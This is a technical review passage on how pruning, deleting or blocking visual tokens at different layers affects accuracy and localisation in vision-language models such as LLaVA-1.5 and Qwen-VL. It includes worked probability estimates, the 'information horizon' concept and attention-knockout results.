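Pruning can remove most of a model's localisation ability while its general scores stay high. Yin and colleagues tested ten pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a third of the visual tokens left, three methods (HiPrune, EADP and SID) kept between 93.9% and 98.1% of the model's general performance but only 9.5% to 14.0% of its localisation performance. EADP is also one of the better methods in the nine-benchmark comparison above, which includes no localisation test.

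Lost content may not be the only reason for such a collapse. Wang and colleagues found that renumbering the remaining tokens also badly damages localisation. A comparison of pruning methods should therefore state how each one numbers the tokens, because a poor result might come from the numbering rather than from which tokens were pruned.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a perfect choice of object tokens would solve the problem. They kept 144 of the 576 tokens in every condition and measured how often the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct one:

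| Tokens kept | RefCOCO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.5 |
| 144 on the target | 39.1 |
| 80 on the target, 64 around its boundary | 42.5 |
| 80 on the target, 64 at random positions in the image | 54.5 |
| 80 on the target, 64 copies of one average token spread over the image | 56.6 |
| 80 on the target, 64 regional averages spread over the image | 63.0 |

The object's tokens alone were clearly not enough for an accurate box. Adding tokens elsewhere in the image helped, even when they were all copies of one average with no information about any particular place. This suggests that the model needs tokens at positions throughout the image to locate the object. Regional averages, which also describe what is in each area, restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

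Deleting tokens removes both their content and their positions, whereas replacing them with a mean token leaves the positions occupied. In experiments on single objects, the two methods can therefore give different localisation results even if they remove the same evidence.

Fan and colleagues found that localisation improved when they deleted dead tokens, about 30% of the image. That may be consistent with the finding above, because some 400 tokens remained, perhaps enough to cover the picture. Yin and colleagues kept only 144, and in the worst condition all of them were in one place.

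### The chance of losing a whole object

Random pruning removes many tokens but rarely all the tokens of an object that covers more than a few patches. Suppose a method keeps 64 of 576 tokens at random, or 11%, and an object covers $k$ tokens. The chance that none of the object's tokens survives is

$$P(\text{all lost}) = \binom{576-k}{64} \Big/ \binom{576}{64} \approx \left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^k$$

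| Tokens that contain the object's information | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.2 |
| 12 | 24% | 1.3 |
| 33 | 1.8% | 3.7 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 5.1 |

The rows for 12 and 33 tokens match the average object in the experiment by Neo and colleagues, first alone and then with its ring of neighbours. Random pruning to 64 tokens would delete all 33 in fewer than 2% of cases. Targeted replacement can therefore cause large losses even though pruning causes small ones, because targeted replacement removes the duplicates together, while pruning usually leaves at least one.

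A rough estimate shows how small the effect on a benchmark could be. When Neo and colleagues asked whether an object was in the image, replacing the object's tokens changed 15% of the correct answers, and replacing the ring as well changed 51%. Random pruning that deletes all 12 object tokens would also delete most of the ring, so its effect should lie between these figures. Since 24% of such objects lose all their tokens, pruning would change about 4% to 12% of the correct "yes" answers. About half of POPE's questions concern objects that aren't in the picture, so the overall loss would be perhaps 2 to 6 points. The estimate leaves out objects that lose only some of their tokens, and it depends on deletion and mean replacement doing similar damage.

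The same arithmetic limits what the random controls in object experiments can show. Even the largest control by Neo and colleagues, with 250 random tokens, would include all 12 tokens of an object in fewer than one in 20,000 pictures, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing a whole object of the same size.

Spreading the tokens evenly protects medium-sized objects even better than random selection does. On a 24 × 24 grid, keeping 64 evenly spaced tokens means keeping every third token in each direction, so an object that covers a block of at least three by three tokens always keeps at least one. An object two tokens wide and one high is still lost 78% of the time, almost as often as with random selection. The better protection of medium-sized objects may partly explain why Jia and colleagues found that an evenly spaced grid of 64 tokens did better than random tokens on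 four of five benchmarks.

Text is more fragile because a reader usually needs every part of a word. If a word is legible only when all its tokens survive, keeping 64 of 576 tokens at random preserves a two-token word 1.2% of the time, and keeping half of them preserves a five-token word about 3% of the time. The encoder's mixing of neighbouring patches must make up for some of this, since LLaVA-NeXT still scored 61.5 on DocVQA after random removal of half the tokens.

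These calculations suggest a test that would connect the two kinds of experiment. After random pruning, one could group the questions by how many of the relevant object's tokens survived and compare accuracy across the groups. If duplicated evidence explains why pruning works, accuracy should stay high with one or two surviving tokens and drop sharply with none. If accuracy hardly drops even with none, the answers come mainly from context, the question, or information that the encoder has copied into other tokens. A control with the object removed from the image would help separate these causes.

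## Removing visual tokens at different depths of the language model

Deleting an object's visual tokens before layer 3 of the language model may change the answer even if deleting them before layer 25 does not. By layer 25, attention in the previous 24 layers could already have moved information from those tokens into the question's text tokens, so an unchanged answer after the later deletion doesn't show that the answer never depended on the object.

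The text tokens keep this information because each layer adds an update to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector. If the experimenter removes all visual tokens just before layer $c$ of a model with $L$ layers, the final vector of text token $t$ is

$$h_t^{L} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{c-1} u_t^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=c}^{L} \tilde{u}_t^{\ell}$$

Here $h_t^0$ is the token's starting vector, $u_t^{\ell}$ is an update the model calculated with the visual tokens in place, and $\tilde{u}_t^{\ell}$ is an update it calculated without them. If $c = 1$, none of the updates contain anything from the image, and if $c = 25$, the first 24 do.

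Suppose the question is "What colour is the cup?" Information about the colour moves from the cup's visual tokens to the word "cup" in layers 8 to 14, then in layers 16 to 20 to the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Deleting the cup's tokens before layer 3 therefore loses the colour, but deleting them before layer 25 changes nothing, even though the answer came entirely from them. The transfers happen in the middle layers, where Chowdhury and colleagues found that models are most sensitive to mean replacement.

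### The information horizon

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much a single visual token can still contribute at a given layer. They calculate the score of token $k$ at layer $i$ as follows:

1. Run the model normally through its first $i$ layers, with the question and all visual tokens.
2. Remove every visual token except $k$, run the remaining layers, and record the probability $p_k$ of the first token of the correct answer.
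3. Remove token $k$ as well, run the remaining layers again, and record the new probability, $p_{\text{text}}$.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first:

$$I_i(V_k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.62 with one visual token kept after layer $i$ and 0.55 with none kept, that token scores 0.07. The 0.55 still reflects the image, because the question tokens have already attended to the visual tokens for $i$ layers. The score therefore measures only what the token can add after layer $i$.

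The paper calls these removals pruning, but its formula multiplies the vectors by zero. If the code also zeroes the vectors and leaves their positions in the sequence, those positions take up attention and soon fill with content from earlier tokens, as described for zeroing. They could copy content from token $k$, and more of them could do so if token $k$ is near the top of the image, because more positions come after it.

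In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores differ widely between tokens in the first seven layers. In one photograph, the tokens on a baseball player scored high and those on the grass scored low. The differences shrink from layer 9, and by layer 16 every token scores close to zero. Wu and colleagues define the information horizon as the layer after which all visual tokens can be removed without loss of accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, it is at about layer 16 for MME and layer 24 for TextVQA. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it is at about layer 20 for MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and about layer 27 for TextVQA and OCRBench. That model has only 28 layers, so it needs its visual tokens almost to the end when it reads text. InternVL3.5-8B shows the same difference between tasks, with horizons at about layers 20 and 34.

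Wu and colleagues conclude that the horizon depends on the task's visual complexity and the model's visual ability. The evidence about tasks is good, because the horizon moved between tasks within each model. The evidence about ability is weaker, because it comes from a few models that also differ in depth, training and number of visual tokens.

The exact layer also depends on how much loss one accepts. *Find the Fungible* (2026) places the horizon for text-heavy benchmarks later than layer 25, the layer at which a method called HiDrop removes all visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B. A fixed cut-off like this is too early for some questions and later than necessary for others.

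The horizon explains why careful token selection stops outperforming random selection in deep layers. If the remaining layers use no information from the visual tokens, it doesn't matter which ones are kept. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at a single layer, which they varied. When that layer was between 16 and 20, none of the pruning methods they tested did better than random selection on three benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 87.5% of the tokens removed, random selection became competitive starting at layer 21 for MME and layer 24 for TextVQA.

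Their pruning results also show that reading text depended on keeping some visual tokens in the last three layers, though a random selection was good enough. In one comparison, they pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in an early layer with a diversity method called DART and then again near the end, keeping half the tokens on average over all layers. On TextVQA, removing all remaining visual tokens at layer 26 gave 76.3%, while keeping a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 onwards gave 82.7%. The unpruned model scored 85.4%. On MMBench, a set of general questions, the two pruned versions scored almost the same, at 79.4% and 79.6%.

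### What the keep-one-token score can miss

The score tests each visual token alone, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination, just as adding one region to an empty picture finds the two dogs but misses the two cups. This probably affects text most, because one token may contain half a letter that means nothing without the other half. An average score near zero therefore doesn't prove that the tokens are useless together. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for the horizon in a separate experiment, where they removed all visual tokens at once and accuracy held up.

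They also compared their keep-one score with the opposite test, which removes only one token. When they pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 3, ranking tokens by the keep-one score worked as well or better, especially when few tokens remained. They attribute this to redundancy, since removing one of several similar tokens hardly changes the probability. The keep-one score makes sense for choosing which tokens to keep, but neither test finds evidence that is both duplicated and useful only in combination, such as the three dogs when two are needed.

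A more serious problem with the claim that low-scoring tokens are harmful is that the score depends on the correct answer. When Wu and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 75% of tokens at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, performance rose by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. They take these gains as evidence that the score identifies useful information, but the pruned model benefits from information about the answer that an ordinary user doesn't have.

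This selection could raise accuracy even if the scores were pure noise. Suppose the effects of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens on the correct answer are random and additive, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The 144 tokens with the highest scores would then have an average effect of about 1.27σ and a total effect of about 183σ in favor of the correct answer. The total for a random set of 144 would typically be only about 12σ, in either direction. Real effects aren't additive, but the example shows that accuracy can rise even if the discarded tokens weren't harmful.

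The larger gain on MME fits this explanation. MME questions are yes/no, so the first token is the whole answer, and a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A TextVQA answer can be any word in the picture, so it is harder to correct by selecting tokens.

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, attention distraction. In a photograph of giraffes, the keep-one scores were highest on the animals, while much of the model's attention went to the grass. By their explanation, removing the grass would force attention back to the giraffes. Both explanations may be partly right. To separate them, one could rank the tokens by their effect on a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the pruned model often gave that wrong answer, the selection would be steering the model toward a chosen answer and not just removing distractions.

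The answer key doesn't affect the horizon, because removing every visual token doesn't require choosing among them. For attribution, it would be better to base the score on the model's actual answer instead of the correct one. Otherwise, a token that caused a mistake gets a low or negative score, even though the model's answer depended on it.

### Long answers need the image for longer

Most of these benchmarks ask for a word or an option letter. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed all visual tokens after a chosen layer and found that single-token answers recovered with fewer layers of visual processing than longer outputs did. Longer outputs came close to the full model's only when the visual tokens stayed until the later layers.

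Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight recent models that write out their reasoning. They removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers throughout the answer and kept the other tokens in their original positions. The model could therefore still use the image in its earlier layers when producing each new word. WeMath contains visual mathematics problems, LogicVista contains logic puzzles, and HallusionBench tests whether illusions and false premises mislead the model.

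| Accuracy (%) with visual tokens removed from | No layers | Last 5 | Last 10 | Last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, WeMath | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 25.7 |

The 32B model, which has 64 layers, lost about 20 points on WeMath even though it kept the visual tokens for more than three quarters of its depth. Keeping them for five more layers prevented almost the entire loss. In the 8B model, which has 36 layers, none of the tested cut-offs was safe on LogicVista. The horizon exists in that some final layers don't need the image, but it can be very late.

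Sammani and Deligiannis also removed the visual tokens from every layer partway through the answer. On LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 34.4% when they did this after 50 generated tokens, and to 49.1% after 200. They conclude that visual dependence becomes weak at around 200 tokens. On HallusionBench, this test provides little evidence because most answers had probably ended before 200 tokens. The average reduction in prompt tokens at that point was only 1.3% for this model, counting as zero any answer that had already ended or that became longer than the original.

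The number of words a model has already written may matter less than whether they contain the information the question requires. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions. A model correctly says that the only yellow star is in the lower left, and must then count the green objects in that quadrant. The first answer doesn't give the other objects' colours, so the model must get them from somewhere else.

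In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting tasks, blocking the answer's access to the visual tokens while the model reasoned lowered accuracy, unless the prompt listed the objects with their colours. The same list without the colours didn't prevent the loss. Replacing the stored image information with that of another scene shifted the model's answers towards the other scene's count, though the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colours. This shift is stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy that the answers depended on the image information, because they followed the inserted content.

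### Attention knockout

Deleting a token at some layer removes it for every later token, whereas attention knockout blocks only chosen connections and leaves the token in place. Neo and colleagues used knockout to test whether the last position in LLaVA-1.5 gets information about an object directly from that object's visual tokens. On their 100 open questions, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen visual tokens in windows of about ten layers. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

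| Visual tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All except object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object and its ring did the most damage in layers 15 to 24, leaving 0.82 of the accuracy. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly in the middle to late layers. With about 90 questions, the difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is six or seven answers, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The loss in layers 21 to 31 suggests that the model needs visual tokens until a later layer for these open questions than for the yes/no questions of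 MME, where LLaVA-1.5 could do without all its visual tokens from layer 16.

Much of the information reaches the last position indirectly. On these questions, blocking the direct connection from the object and its ring to the last position in every layer left 0.67 of the accuracy, whereas overwriting the same tokens with the mean token left 0.13. For roughly half of the answers, the model needed those tokens but not the direct connection. The cluster of mean tokens may have caused some of the difference by disturbing the model, but hardly all of it.

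Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model collects a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens. They blocked that row from attending to the other visual tokens, and accuracy didn't change in any window. The model therefore doesn't need such a summary to identify objects, although it could still use one when available.

Information from blocked tokens can also reach the answer through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that when the answer position can't attend to the question, it can still attend to the punctuation and instructions that follow, which have already copied the question's content. Blocking the direct connection therefore measures only what that connection adds to these indirect routes. Information from an object's visual tokens can likewise reach the answer through the question or other visual tokens.

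The detour also affects experiments that block many visual tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked the text's access to the 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens that received the least attention, and performance remained stable. Blocking the 10% with the most attention more than halved the score on TextVQA. But the blocked 90% could still pass information to the text through the remaining visual tokens, so the stable performance doesn't show that the model could do without the blocked ones.

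Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object tokens, which closed most of these indirect routes. In LLaVA-1.5, this hurt performance most in the early to middle layers and had little effect in the late ones. Neo and colleagues found the largest effect in later layers, but they blocked attention only from the last position. The two results are consistent with a sequence in which the question tokens first attend to the object tokens, and the last position then attends to the question tokens and some visual tokens.

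### The normal route and the fallback

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested which of these routes a model normally uses, the direct route from the visual tokens to the last position or the text route through the words of the question. The experimenters took two pictures for which the same question has different answers. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the vectors of the question's words in every layer with those from its run on the second. The visual tokens then supported one answer and the text tokens another, so the model's answer showed which source had more influence. The experimenters also blocked each connection with knockout in all layers.

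These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs. Localisation here means naming the object's position, such as left or top, instead of drawing a box.

| Task | Answers that follow the visual tokens (%) | Answers that follow the text tokens (%) | Change when image → last position is blocked (points) | Change when image → question is blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 96.7 | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
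| Spatial relations | 8.6 | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation | 10.1 | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For recognition, nearly all answers followed the visual tokens, yet blocking the direct route did not hurt performance, apparently because the model used the text route instead. In support of this, when the experimenters replaced the picture with pure noise and inserted the text vectors from a run with the real photograph, the model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. The vectors for the question's words therefore contained the object's identity, but the model mostly used the visual tokens when both were available.

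This is the clearest evidence that a model may use a connection even when knocking it out has no effect. Osaka and colleagues state the same limit for their own experiments. However, the replacement test creates a conflict that never occurs in normal use, where the visual tokens and the question's words come from the same picture. The test shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, which is probably but not necessarily the one it relies on when they agree.

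The preferred route also changes with the question. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition shifted towards the text route, perhaps because the model could compare the picture with each option while reading the list. Rewording the question without adding options did not cause this shift. In a conversation, the text route can also pass through earlier questions. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that the tokens of earlier questions carry visual context that helps the model find the right part of the image for later ones.

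The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are harder to interpret. On pictures of coloured shapes, the replacement test again suggested that recognition uses the direct route. But blocking the question's words from reading the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its level without an image, while blocking the direct route lowered it by only 0.5 points. The question's words may have to read the image before the last position can use the visual tokens, or cutting so many connections in every layer may disturb the model. Knockout alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

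The information horizon marks the layer where the model can do without the visual tokens. Because of the fallback, this may be earlier than the layer where the model stops using them. In Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the visual tokens with those of another picture could still change which object the model named, even in late layers. A model like this might keep its accuracy after losing all visual tokens at such a layer, because it could answer from the question's words instead. To find where a model stops using the visual tokens, an experimenter could replace them with those of another picture at each layer and note the layer from which the answer no longer changes.
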